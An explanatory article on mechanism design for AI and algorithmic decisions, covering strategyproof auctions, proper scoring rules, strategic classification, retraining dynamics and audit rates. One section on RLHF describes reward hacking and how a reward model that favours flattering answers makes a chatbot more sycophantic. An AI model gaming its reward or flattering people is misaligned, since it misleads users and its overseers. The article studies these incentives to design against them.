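# Mechanism design for fairer AI systems: rewarding honesty and penalising exploitation in feedback loops

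## What is mechanism design, and what does exploitation mean in an AI feedback loop?

Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that studies how to write rules for people who act in their own interests. A mechanism designer starts with a desired result, such as an honest answer or a sale to the buyer who wants the goods most, and looks for a game whose players will produce it, whereas most of game theory takes a game as given and works out how people will play it. Leonid Hurwicz laid the foundations in 1960. He shared the 2007 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, who had refined and applied the theory.

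They all worked on the problem of private information, which is information that one participant has and the others cannot see. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) gives the examples of well-insured workers who claim to be sick and people who understate how much they would benefit from a joint project so that they can pay less. Companies that use AI face the same problem wherever they depend on what people tell them. A bank cannot see whether an applicant's stated income is real, and a company that trains a chatbot on people's ratings cannot see whether the raters read the answers.

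A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report or do into outcomes, rewards and penalties. The designer is whoever sets those rules, such as a lender, a platform, an AI laboratory or the operator of a benchmark. For example, suppose two children each want as much cake as possible, and the rule is that one cuts and the other chooses first. The cutter expects to be left with the smaller piece and so cuts evenly. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) replaces the children with two AI agents and adds a human who wants equal shares. The human can get equal shares by changing the rule, without making the agents less greedy.

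The even cut is part of an equilibrium, a state in which no participant gains by changing behaviour alone. A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest play is each participant's best choice when the others are honest. It is strategyproof, a stronger condition, if honest play is best whatever the others do. Suppose a firm pays two raters only when their verdicts match. If one of them is honest, and honest people usually agree, the other does best to be honest too. But if one ticks "good" every time, the other earns more by doing the same. So the scheme is incentive compatible but not strategyproof, and it has a bad equilibrium in which both raters always tick "good" and always get paid. Many mechanisms have inferior equilibria like this. In 1977, Maskin gave the first general account of when a designer can eliminate them.

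### An auction in which lying gains nothing

The second-price auction is the standard example of a strategyproof mechanism. Each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder gets the item but pays the second-highest bid. Say Ann, Ben and Cal value the item at 10, 8 and 5, and bid those amounts. Ann wins, pays 8 and gains 2. Ben and Cal get nothing and pay nothing.

None of them could have done better by lying. Ann's bid determines whether she wins, but not what she pays. If she bids 9 or 50, she still wins and pays 8; if she bids 7, she loses the item and her gain of 2. Ben can win only by bidding above 10, and then he pays 10 for something worth 8 to him. Cal would lose 5 in the same way. Cal can raise Ann's price by 1 by bidding 9, but he gains nothing from it.

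Garg gives the general argument in *Networks and Markets*, a set of lecture notes from Cornell Tech. If a bidder values the item at v and the highest rival bid is B, winning gains her v − B, however high she bid. An honest bid wins when v is above B, so she profits, and loses when v is below B, when winning would lose her money. This is true whether or not her rivals are honest, which makes the auction strategyproof. If the winner paid her own bid instead, Ann would gain nothing by bidding 10. She would want to bid just over 8, so she would have to guess Ben's bid.

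The second-price rule also has weaknesses. The proof only covers bidders who lie alone. If Ann bribes Ben to bid 4, her price falls to 5. She also has to trust the seller to report the second bid truthfully, and a seller who invents a bid of 9.50 makes an extra 1.50. Economists call an auction credible if bidders don't have to trust the seller in this way, and Garg notes that no static, one-shot auction is both credible and strategyproof.

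### The revelation principle and its limits

Designers care about honest play partly because of a theorem called the revelation principle. If a designer can get an outcome in equilibrium from a mechanism in which people scheme, she can also get it from one in which they report the truth. *Mechanism Design*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, explains this with an imaginary program that sits between the participants and the original mechanism. Each participant tells the program the truth, and the program then acts in the original mechanism as strategically as she would have. She has no reason to lie to the program because it can "optimally lie for the agent".

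A designer can therefore search only among honest mechanisms, though even the best of these may not be good. The Academy's example is the sale of a piano. Erika owns it, Peter might buy it, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. They write down prices at the same time and, if his is higher, trade at the midpoint. If both wrote honest prices, every worthwhile sale would happen. But Erika does better by writing a little more than the piano is worth to her, and Peter by writing a little less. If their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each follows a simple linear bidding strategy, even in the best equilibrium they trade only when his value exceeds hers by at least 1/4. If the piano is worth 0.5 to her and 0.7 to him, they miss a sale that would have left them better off by 0.2 in total. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism with voluntary participation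 captures all such gains.

Mechanisms that can't use payments are more limited still. In the textbook's example, three colleagues are choosing a day for a meeting. Each states how much each day is worth to them, and the day with the highest total wins. If everyone is honest, the totals are 14 for Monday, 19 for Tuesday and 16 for Wednesday. Alice values Tuesday at 8 and Wednesday at 10. If she says 2 for Tuesday, its total drops to 13 and Wednesday wins. Giving a rival's product a one-star rating is the same tactic. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, with three or more possible outcomes and no payments, the only strategyproof mechanisms make one participant a dictator. Charging Alice the amount by which her participation reduces the others' total value removes her incentive to lie. If she is honest, she gets Tuesday for a payment of 3, a net gain of 5, whereas lying gets her Wednesday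 for a payment of 8, a net gain of 2.

### Scoring an honest probability

Designers can take similar care in drawing out beliefs. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that weather forecasters would start "playing the system", working out which forecast would score well instead of studying the weather. He proposed penalising the square of the error.

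Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% and who reports a probability r. If it rains her penalty is (1 − r)², and if it stays dry her penalty is r². She expects, on average,

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r²

At r = 0.7 this comes to 0.21. If she claims certainty, r = 1, it comes to 0.30, and if she plays safe at r = 0.5 it comes to 0.25. Multiply out the brackets and the expression turns into 0.21 + (r − 0.7)², so each departure from her real belief costs her exactly its own square. (Brier's formula adds up the errors on "rain" and on "no rain", which doubles all these figures.)

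Without the squaring, she would do better to overstate her confidence. If the penalty were simply the distance between forecast and outcome, her expected penalty would be 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, which is 0.42 for an honest forecast of 0.7 and 0.30 for a claim of certainty.

A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state their true beliefs. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. They also point out that a designer can easily lose this property by restating a score as an improvement on a reference forecast, as meteorologists often do. The resulting "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. Forecasters don't always welcome proper scores either. When members of the US Weather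 Bureau tried Brier's score on six-hour rain forecasts, Brier attributed some of the early criticism to disillusionment at how rarely they could forecast rain with confidence.

All of this needs an outcome to score against. Some judgments will never have one, such as which of two poems is better. For these, researchers use peer prediction, which scores a report by how well it helps predict other people's reports.

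### A rule, a reaction and a new rule

Many AI systems operate in a feedback loop, where their outputs change people's behaviour and that behaviour becomes the next input. An auction, by contrast, ends when the item changes hands. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls these loops "adversarial" when people react strategically to past decisions to get better ones, and gives the example of a college that publishes its admission rule.

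A hypothetical lender trains a model on old loans, finds that people with small card debts usually repay, and announces that a balance under $2,000 will count in an applicant's favour. Maria spends a year paying down her cards. Tom moves his balance onto his brother's card the week before he applies, and moves it back afterwards. Joan sees that she has no chance and goes to a credit union. The lender approves Maria and Tom, and Tom later defaults. When the lender retrains its model on the year's loans, a low balance predicts repayment less well, because the data mix people who cleared their debts with people who hid them. The lender then requires a lower balance, held for two years, so Maria will have to do more next time to show that she is likely to repay.

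Tom was gaming his score, because he raised it without improving the quality that the lender wanted to measure. Exploiting a feedback loop means gaming it in this way. Maria improved, since she raised her score by raising the quality itself. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, uses the same example of paying off debt and formally defines a change from x to x̂ as an improvement when h\*(x) < h\*(x̂), where h\* gives a person's true quality. Joan neither gamed her score nor improved; she adapted in an ordinary way that nobody has any reason to punish, though her absence still changes the lender's next batch of data.

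Telling these apart in practice is hard. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) does it by classifying each feature as gameable or not. In its example, a school-enrolment model uses a child's age, household income, area code and grade-1 report card, only some of which a family can game. When a rejected applicant changes several features to get accepted, the procedure holds the gameable ones at their old values before it checks whether the applicant's true standing has changed. This doesn't work for card debt, which Maria improved and Tom gamed, because the lender saw only the balance and not how each of them changed it.

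What happened to the lender's model is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Charles Goodhart made the point about British monetary policy in 1975. As a law it is a little too strong, since card debt stopped being a decent measure only because there was an easier way to lower it than paying it off.

Making a rule clearer can increase harm. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates firms under a regulator with a fixed threshold. When the modellers replaced an ambiguous rule with one that firms could compute, a measure of how much conduct was near the threshold rose from 0.367 to 0.411, and consumer harm rose from 0.175 to 0.202. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions and don't prove that real firms behave this way.

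In that simulation, frequent updating lowered the harm but did not reliably stop firms from searching for the edge. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) uses a different model and finds that faster retraining can lead to a state in which gaming by unqualified users prevails. Imperfect classifiers in that model also push people to over-adapt, much as Maria's lender pushes her. Better detection of gaming eased the problem, and so did recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a better decision.

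### When the player is a language model

Many chatbots learn from their users and raters through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rawat (2026) describes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. People find it hard to give a paragraph a meaningful score but easy to say which of two they prefer, so a company shows raters pairs of answers and records their choices. It then uses these choices to train a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score. The larger the gap between two scores, the more likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring answer; a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance. Finally, the company trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying far from its starting point. Without that penalty, the chatbot drifts towards poor answers that the reward model overrates. This is an example of reward hacking,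 which means earning a high training or test score in a way the designers did not intend. Rawat also stresses that the company is running a mechanism from the moment it hires raters, who may be inattentive or have their own agendas.

For a chatbot, an incentive need only mean that training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The model doesn't have to think about the reward, as an employee might think about a bonus. In the formula Rawat gives for the ideal end point of RLHF, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose a candid answer and a flattering one start out equally likely, and the reward model scores the flattering one higher by 1. With λ = 0.5, the flattering answer becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the candid one. If these are the only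 two answers, its share rises from 50% to 88%, whether or not the model represents the reward.

Some models may also reason about how their trainers score them, and the economist's picture of a calculating player fits those models better. The distinction matters in practice because a new rule alone will not make the cake-cutting agents that Zhang and colleagues imagine cut evenly. The cutter must either foresee what the chooser will do or be trained further under that rule.

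### What a designer can do, and what would count as fair

A designer can change the rule itself so that the easiest way to get a good score is to improve real quality. She can also reward reports using a formula under which honest reports score best on average, such as Brier's. Or she can audit reports and actions for honesty, which takes resources, and penalise those who fail. How well these methods work depends on the player, because loan applicants, people who rate chatbots, companies competing on leaderboards, creators on platforms and AI models in training have different things to hide. Penalties also differ between players. A company can be fined, while a model is penalised with a lower score during training.

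The designer has interests too. The Academy remarks that people with the power to choose an institution will not choose it just because it is efficient, and that their choice is likely to reflect what they want. A seller can use mechanism design to extract as much money as possible from honest buyers, so an incentive-compatible mechanism is not necessarily fair.

For a mechanism, "fairer" can mean that competitors face the same rules, that cheats gain no advantage over honest people, and that measures against cheats place no undue burden on the honest. A mechanism can do well on one of these and badly on another. The lender's tightened rule applies to everyone and makes Tom's trick harder, but it still treats Maria badly, because she bears the consequences of what Tom did. An audit can also harm honest participants through false positives, when it wrongly flags them as cheats. Strategyproof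 rules can make competition fairer by reducing the advantage of knowing about rivals. When winners pay their own bids, the bidder who knows most about her rivals has an edge over the one who knows nothing, but in a second-price auction that knowledge doesn't help a bidder acting alone.

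## Can a decision rule be built that people gain nothing by gaming?

The lender in the card-debt example changed its rule only after Tom had gamed it. It could instead have predicted how applicants would respond to a rule, and picked one that would still choose the right people after they responded. This problem is called strategic classification, and Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) model it in *Strategic Classification* as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant.

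Jury moves first and publishes a classifier f, which labels every possible applicant +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant, who represents the applicants, sees f and may change an applicant's features from x to y at a cost of c(x, y). Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so Contestant makes a change only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury's payoff is the share of applicants whose final label is correct for their original features.

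### Anticipating the response

Hardt and colleagues give an example from school admissions. The number of books in a pupil's home correlates strongly with success at school, but parents who know that a school uses this number in admissions can fill an attic with unread books.

Suppose that children from homes with at least 100 books do well at a certain school and other children don't. A place is worth $500 to any family, and a book costs $10. If the school requires 100 books, a family with 51 buys another 49 for $490 and gets in. A family with 50 would have to spend $500, so it doesn't apply. The school therefore admits everyone with 51 books or more. If it requires 149 instead, a family with 100 books buys 49, a family with 99 doesn't apply, and the school admits exactly the children it wanted.

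The school now makes no mistakes, but some families still gain by gaming the rule. The family with 100 books spends $490 on books nobody will read and ends up $10 better off. If it honestly shows its 100 books, the school turns the child away. Every family with 100 to 148 books gains by topping up, so the rule is accurate but not strategyproof.

Here the cost of the books keeps the wrong families out. If the school spared the 100-book family from buying more by admitting everyone who showed 100, the 51-book family would again buy enough to get in. The revelation principle relies on a program that can lie for people at no cost, so it may not apply here, though it seems to imply that a rule people answer honestly could do just as well. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) note in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that theorists have shown the principle can fail in settings of this kind.

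Real applicants have many features, which a rule can combine in countless ways. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for costs that they call separable, which have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

Books fit this form, because a family pays for the books it wants to show minus the books it already owns. Under such costs, everyone who games the rule chooses the accepted profile that is cheapest to show. If that profile costs m before subtracting c₁(x), an applicant gets in whenever m − c₁(x) is less than 2. Any published rule, however elaborate, admits everyone whose c₁(x) is above some cut-off, so Jury only has to find the best cut-off.

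For general cost functions, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that no fast algorithm can always find even a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, unless the problem classes P and PLS turn out to be the same. These results concern the worst case, and a designer may do well enough in an ordinary one. Hardt and colleagues tried their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of the revenue a spammer loses by altering a message, for example by removing a link to malware. Their classifier beat a standard one when there was only a little gaming, and when the cost estimate was well off.

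### Retraining until nothing changes

Most companies use a simpler method, in which they train a model on past behaviour, wait for people to adapt and train it again. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general theory of this process, which they called performative prediction. A prediction is performative if it changes the thing it predicts. Formally, the data come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on the deployed model θ. Strategic classification is a special case.

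Suppose a lender charges higher interest when it expects more defaults, and higher interest pushes more borrowers into default. If the actual default rate is 10% plus half the lender's forecast, a forecast of 10% leads to a default rate of 15%. The lender retrains and forecasts 15%, but the default rate rises to 17.5%. Retraining on that rate raises it to 18.75%, and further rounds bring it closer to 20%. A forecast of 20% leads to a default rate of exactly 20%, so the lender has no reason to retrain.

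Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. A model θ₀ is stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that it itself brings about:

θ₀ = argmin over θ of E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ₀)

Retraining reaches 20% in the example because borrowers react by only half of any change in the forecast, which halves the remaining gap each time. If they reacted by more than the whole change, the gap would grow. In general, repeated retraining converges on a single stable point if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data can move when the model moves by one unit, γ is the least curvature of the loss around its minimum, and β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. In the lender's case, ε is 0.5 and γ/β is 1 because the loss is squared error.

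Gaming may make a scoring rule far less accurate. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule based on three behaviours, the most informative of which was also the easiest to fake. Half the simulated people found faking ten times easier than the rest did. An ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced the error to 1,491, but retraining again raised it to 4,215. After a thousand rounds, retraining still alternated between a rule that relied heavily on the easiest behaviour to fake and one that hardly used it. A rule designed to account for people's responses had an error of 6.9.

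They chose those numbers to show how bad things can get. When they simulated retraining with data from real phone users, its performance came close to that of the anticipating rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For one of the two predicted traits, it ended up below its starting level. Each retrained model is fitted to the last round's behaviour, but deploying the model changes that behaviour. The anticipating rule avoids this problem because it is chosen by comparing candidate rules according to how people would behave under each. Economists call this a Stackelberg solution, in which one player commits to a move knowing how the other will reply.

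### Rewarding study instead of cheating

The unread books don't help the child, but some responses to a rule are beneficial, like Maria's year of paying down her cards. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan ask when a designer can steer people's effort towards improvement and away from gaming.

Suppose a student has ten hours to spend before the end of term. An hour of study adds 3 marks to her exam and 3 to her homework. An hour spent writing crib notes adds 4 marks to the exam alone, and an hour spent copying from a friend adds 4 to the homework alone. If her grade depends only on the exam, she does best by writing crib notes. If her grade is the average of the two marks, an hour of study adds 3 to it and an hour of either kind of cheating adds only 2, so she does best by studying. Studying remains her best choice as long as the exam counts for between 25% and 75% of the grade.

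If cheating gets easier and each kind adds 7 marks an hour, half an hour of each adds 3.5 marks to both the exam and the homework. That is more than an hour of study adds to either. No grading formula that rewards higher marks can then get her to study, so the teacher has to find another measure or make cheating harder.

*Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, a summary of this work, reports exactly when a designer can get the effort she wants, and that if any reasonable rule can do it, a simple linear rule can, such as a weighted average of marks. So if all of a teacher's measures are easier to fake than to earn, a more complex formula won't help. The weights that encourage study may also be the wrong ones for prediction. If exam marks were much the better predictor of success at university, an admissions office that cared only about prediction might give them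 90% of the weight, and students would respond by preparing crib notes instead of studying.

### Do people respond as the theory assumes?

People also adapt to algorithms that don't allocate loans or school places. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, cite TikTok users who changed how they scroll after learning that scrolling shapes their feed, and Uber drivers who changed which rides they accept when the company changed its algorithm. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested for this directly in a lab experiment with a music player they built. They varied what participants knew about its recommendation algorithm and how much their choices would affect what it played later. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they behave strategically on real platforms. Some said they ignore things they like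 so that the platform won't show them too much of the same. The survey shows that the habit is common but doesn't measure how much it distorts a platform's data.

Most of these users are not cheating anybody, and in the 2023 model their behaviour can even help a platform whose interests are close enough to theirs, by giving it clues it would otherwise miss. The data becomes less reliable when the platform uses it for something else, because behaviour under one algorithm is a poor guide to behaviour under another. If Facebook decides that people are choosing their "likes" tactically and starts to measure how long they look at each post, they may start to scroll tactically too. Cen and colleagues suggest that a platform should instead choose an algorithm that its users have no reason to steer and that guarantees them some minimum benefit. This is close to incentive compatibility, and it is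 easier to achieve when the two sides want similar things, as a recommender and a listener often do, than when they don't, as with a lender and a bad borrower.

The best test of that harder case is an experiment that Björkegren and colleagues ran in Nairobi. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that approve loans based on how applicants use their phones, and some borrowers have learnt which behaviour helps them get approved. One man used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid people according to what it inferred about them.

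They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners, and the app recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks it paid everyone the same, which showed how people behaved without incentives. In others it offered a randomly chosen person a randomly chosen reward for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. From these responses the researchers estimated how hard each behaviour was to fake. In their model, each extra unit of faking costs more than the last, and a person shifts a behaviour by

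reward per unit ÷ cost of faking

The estimated cost was about 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. A typical participant would therefore send about 29 extra texts a week if rewarded one cent per text, but make only about 2 extra calls if rewarded one cent per call.

In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings for using a phone like a certain kind of person, such as a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either a standard rule or a robust rule, which was designed to account for faking. They also randomised who saw the formula, along with sliders for working out their pay. The standard income rule paid 0.625 cents for each call made and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule cut the penalty on texts to 0.107 cents, stopped counting incoming texts and added a small penalty for evening texts, which are somewhat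 harder to manipulate. The table gives the typical payment error across all the traits the app tried to infer. An error is the gap between what the app paid and what the person should have received given their true characteristics.

| | Formula kept secret | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

When the formula was published, the robust rule's error was 51 cents (11%) lower than the standard rule's (p = 0.021). Compared with keeping the standard rule secret, publishing it raised the error by 23%, while publishing the robust rule instead raised it by only 9.3%, which is encouraging for anyone who wants lenders to explain their decisions. Secrecy did keep people from gaming effectively, at least during the experiment. Those who saw the formula mostly moved in the direction it rewarded, and those who didn't usually moved the wrong way.

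These gains are modest, and the predictions behind them were weak. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, and even the robust rule's typical error was larger than its average payment. For the income rule alone, the advantage was 19 cents and could easily have been due to chance. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) called an earlier version of the paper *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. "Robust" is the better word, because publishing the formula still made the rule less accurate.

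### When the designer doesn't know what gaming costs

In the game that Hardt and colleagues describe, Jury, the player who sets the decision rule, knows the cost function, and everyone faces the same one. The main objection to this approach is that a real designer seldom knows how much money or effort gaming takes, and it takes some people more than others.

In the school example, suppose half the families can buy books second-hand for $5 each. They can buy up to 99 before a place stops being worth the money. If the school requires 149 books, it admits second-hand buyers who started with as few as 50. If it requires 199 to keep them out, it turns away full-price families who own between 100 and 149 books, all of whom deserve a place. If both kinds of family are spread evenly between 0 and 249 books, the school misjudges more than one child in ten at any threshold below 149 or above 199. Between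 those thresholds it misjudges one in ten, and moving the threshold only changes which children it misjudges.

In Kenya, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming about twice as easy as people at the 10th. Those who described themselves as skilled with technology found it only 9% easier, so most of the difference came from factors the researchers couldn't observe. The robust rule estimates how widely people differ in this ability and puts less weight on behaviours where the differences do the most damage. Much of its advantage came from this step. When the researchers left the unobserved differences out of their model, it predicted the performance of published rules no better than assuming that nobody would game.

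Few lenders can spend months paying customers to fake their behaviour, so the researchers looked for cheaper ways to estimate the costs of faking. They asked 171 people, including academics and online workers in the US, to guess how Kenyans would respond to each reward. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, in simulations of a published income rule, costs based on the guesses cut the error from $3.88 to $3.64, compared with $3.59 for the measured costs. For intelligence, the costs based on guesses made almost no difference.

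Another problem is that a loan applicant may apply only once, whereas the Kenyan participants took part for many weeks. In a later online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) repeatedly drew a single week for each participant and estimated the costs again. Averaged over many draws, the costs of the different behaviours were almost identical to the originals (correlation above 0.99). The method was much worse at estimating how costs differ between people. Its estimate of how much technical skill helps varied greatly between draws and, on average, had the wrong sign. A lender that sees each applicant once might therefore learn that texts are easier to fake than calls, but not which applicants find faking easy.

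A lender that can check claims has another way to learn. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies a firm that starts out not knowing how much applicants gain by faking, and finds out by auditing them. The firm's regret is the total it loses compared with a firm that knew from the start. With one way to fake and gains that vary smoothly across applicants, regret after T rounds grows in proportion to √T. If many applicants stand to gain exactly the same amount, it grows in proportion to T^(2/3). After 10,000 rounds, regret is 100 in the first case and about 464 in the second, up to a constant factor. In both cases, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

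So designers can learn a good deal about how hard gaming is, though more about how this varies between behaviours than between people. Their findings can also go out of date, for instance when AI makes a document easier to forge. The Kenyan team tried to allow for people getting better at gaming by holding focus groups on the best ways to fake each behaviour and discussing these with participants, but this covered only the tricks people could think of at the time.

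### What a scoring rule can't do

Even a designer who knows how much people differ has to give up information. Suppose a credit score uses one feature, which would predict repayment perfectly if nobody faked it, and gives it a weight of w. People fake more when the weight is higher, and some find it easier than others. The lender can subtract the average amount of faking but can't tell who did more of it. If the feature and the ease of faking each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, the expected squared error is

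(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term is what the lender loses by giving a good feature too little weight, and the second is the noise that faking adds. Full weight (w = 1) gives an error of 1, the same as ignoring the feature (w = 0). The best weight is about 0.59, with an error of 0.29. Retraining would settle at a stable point of about 0.68, with a slightly higher error of 0.32. If people differ ten times as much in how easily they fake, the best weight falls to 0.16 and the error rises to 0.77, so the lender loses most of the information the feature could have provided.

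Ebrahimi and Franceschetti describe a lender that scores applicants on income, a credential and the assets they report. The asset figure is informative when applicants are honest, but it is easy to invent. If the lender can change only the scoring rule, it has to give that figure less weight or drop it, which hurts honest applicants whose assets would have raised their scores. For example, a retired woman with large savings and a small pension may be turned down because other applicants could falsely report the same savings. To give her savings their full weight, the lender would have to check them.

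## How large must a penalty be, and how often must someone check?

A lender that never checks applicants' claims can't make much use of them. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2021) prove that if people lose nothing by lying and nobody audits them, they report honestly only under scoring rules that ignore their reports. Auditing every claim would take time and money, so the lender wants to know the fewest audits that will keep applicants honest.

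### What a cheat stands to lose

Economists usually start from Gary Becker's theory of deterrence. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from anything else they could do with their time and money. If the offence brings in Y, the chance of conviction is p and the penalty is f, the offender's expected utility is

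p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U measures how much she values a sum of money. For someone who cares only about the average sum, this comes to Y − pf, so she offends if Y is greater than pf. A passenger who could dodge a $3 fare at the risk of a $60 fine has no reason to do it if inspectors check more than one journey in twenty.

A fine of $120 would deter her just as well with half as many inspections. Inspectors cost money, and raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker therefore concluded that society should catch very few of these offenders and punish them severely, though that is hard on anyone wrongly convicted. He thought the same reasoning might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished the few people they convicted so harshly.

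Judges tend to believe that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In Becker's theory, this is true only of people who like risk, who would rather face a small chance of a huge fine than a larger chance of a modest one. Becker cites data on seven serious crimes in the United States that fit the judges' view.

### An audit rate for each claim

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti combine this kind of deterrence with a scoring rule. In their model, a firm publishes the rule, the penalty for faking, and the probability p that an audit will expose a fake, given separately for each feature that people can fake. The stakes, Δ, are the difference between what an applicant gets if the firm accepts her and what she gets if it catches her faking. In their example, acceptance is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so Δ is 2.

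An applicant in this example falls just short of the bar. She can reach it honestly by earning a credential, which costs her 0.6. She can also fake her assets for 0.2 or her income for 0.3. Audits add p × Δ to the cost of each fake:

| Audit rate | Earn the credential | Fake assets | Fake income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

At 5% she still fakes her assets, and at 40% she earns the credential. But the firm doesn't need to audit as much as 40% of claims. It deters a fake if

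p × Δ ≥ cost of the best honest alternative − cost of the fake

Faking assets saves her 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the firm has to audit 0.4 ÷ 2 = 20% of asset claims. Faking income saves her 0.3, so the firm has to audit 15% of income claims. The firm must meet both thresholds, because if it audits only assets, she will fake her income instead.

These rates depend on the penalty and on how hard it is to be honest. If the firm can only reject a cheat, the stakes fall to 1 and the thresholds double to 40% and 30%. If the credential cost 0.4 instead of 0.6, auditing 10% of asset claims and 5% of income claims would be enough, so a designer can reduce audits by making it easier to improve. If the applicant could not earn the credential, her only honest option would be to go without the loan. Faking her assets would then leave her 0.8 better off, and the firm would have to audit 40% of asset claims.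 At that rate she would give up on the loan, because she could not improve.

The calculation assumes that a small lie is as easy to detect as a big one. If big lies are easier to spot, an applicant may do better by telling small ones about several features.

### Getting a useful feature back

Audits can let a lender use a feature it would otherwise have to ignore, such as the retired woman's savings. Suppose that 40 of every 100 applicants have savings of $100,000 and will repay, while the other 60 have no savings and won't. If nobody audits and applicants lose little by lying, all 100 tick the top box on the form, "$100,000 or more", and the lender has to accept everyone or no one. If a bad loan loses as much as a good one earns, the lender accepts no one.

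If the lender audits 40% of claims, with the same costs and stakes as before, the 60 applicants without savings no longer gain by lying. They have no honest way to qualify, so they don't apply. The lender can accept the other 40 based on the savings figure alone, and it has to audit only 16 of them.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that audits are most valuable for a feature that predicts well, is easy to fake and has a maximum value. Without a maximum, the lender might be able to raise the required value until it was too hard to fake, as the school did when it asked for 149 books instead of 100. Audits add little if the feature was a poor predictor to begin with.

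Those 16 audits will all find that the applicant told the truth, so the lender will be tempted to stop auditing to save money. If applicants expect it to stop, they will start lying again. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the firm commits to its published audit rates. If a firm keeps its rates secret, applicants respond to whatever rates they imagine.

### Why some cheating remains

Becker asks "how many offenses should be permitted", and the answer is rarely none. Suppose that 100 of a lender's 1,000 applicants would fake their assets if they expected to gain from it, and that each would save 0.4 by doing so. Ninety of them would lose 2 if caught. The other ten would lose only the loan, worth 1, because their credit is already too bad for a black mark to matter. Auditing 20% of applicants at random deters the 90, but deterring the other ten requires auditing 40%.

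If an audit costs $10 and each fake prevented saves $100, the first 200 audits cost $2,000 and save $9,000. Another 200 would cost $2,000 and save at most $1,000. The lender does best to stop at a 20% audit rate and tolerate the ten remaining fakes. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove a general version of this result, in which a firm using a single audit rate deters the people with most to lose and tolerates the rest. Finding some fakes in the data therefore doesn't show that the audits have failed. Once a rate is high enough to deter everyone, raising it further prevents no more cheating but exposes more honest people to false accusations.

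### Dividing up a limited number of audits

If each applicant has only one feature worth faking, dividing audits between features is fairly easy. The lender should put the next audit where it will deter the most harmful cheating per dollar, which may not be where people tell the biggest lies.

The problem gets much harder when applicants have several overlapping ways to cheat and the lender has a fixed number of audits. A woman who could fake either her income or her job title won't be deterred unless the lender audits both often enough. To deter a man who could fake either his job title or his assets, the lender must audit a different pair. If it has enough audits to guard 20 of 40 features, it has about 138 billion combinations to choose from. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the problem is NP-hard in general. It is manageable when there are only a few features, or when the lender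 can buy as many audits as it likes at a fixed price each and cares only about how many people it deters.

A designer also has to decide whom to audit. Estornell and colleagues consider agencies that score people partly on official records and partly on what they report about themselves, as some services for homeless people do. In their model, lying has no downside unless an audit exposes it, in which case the liar loses the benefit and pays a fine. If everyone who scores above a threshold gets the benefit, auditing every suspicious report with the same probability leaves the least incentive to lie. A report is suspicious if it clears the threshold but someone with the same official records could truthfully have given answers that fell short.

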